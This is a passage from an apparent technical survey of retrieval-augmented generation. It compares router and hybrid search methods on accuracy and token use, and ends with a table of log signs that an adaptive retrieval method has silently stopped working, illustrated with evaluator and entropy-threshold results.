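If each collection is weighted by the number of questions the published averages imply, the hybrid would score about 45% overall, slightly above the router. The router's advantage is therefore that it uses fewer tokens. A typical router used 7,500 tokens per Wikipedia question, compared with the hybrid's 22,000, and 58,600 per legal question, compared with 230,000. It scored about three points lower than the hybrid on each collection.

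Routers did best when they received information about both the question and the collection. On the Wikipedia questions, they averaged 35.8% correct answers with both kinds of information and 26.4% with only one. SKR uses only the question, so it lacks information about the collection.

Simply asking a model to choose which sources to search is unlikely to work. When Xu and colleagues tried this with three Qwen3 models, the models often did worse than when every source was searched, and sometimes worse than with no search at all. Larger models were hardly better at choosing.

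### Signs of failure in the logs

A method can stop working without an error message, for example after a change of model or subject. To notice this, the operator needs to log each question's scores, the action taken, the fallback used and whether the model abstained, and have a person regularly check a sample of answers. The table lists warning signs.

| Sign in the log | Likely cause |
|---|---|
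| Nearly every question gets the same grade | The thresholds or the evaluator do not suit the subject |
| A high grade goes with mostly wrong answers | The evaluator recognises the topic but not the answer |
| The share of questions searched jumps after a model update | The old threshold does not suit the new model |
| The model often abstains when the trigger skipped the search | The trigger overestimates what the model knows |
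| The score improves although the method almost never acts | Something else changed, such as the prompt |
| Good and bad sets pass equally often | The filter cannot tell them apart |

In Yalavarthi's tests of CRAG's evaluator, the first sign appeared on science questions, nearly all of which the evaluator graded Ambiguous, and the second appeared on questions about religion. The system still answered most of the science questions correctly, so an operator watching only the overall score would not have noticed that the evaluator was contributing almost nothing.

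The third sign can appear even if the new model is better. In Wang, Wei and Ling's experiments, a method based on average entropy, with the same threshold of 0.8 for both models, triggered a search for 2.8% of TriviaQA questions with Qwen2.5-7B and 52.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without retrieval, Llama scored 80.8 and Qwen 60.8, but the searches reduced Llama's score to 74.4.
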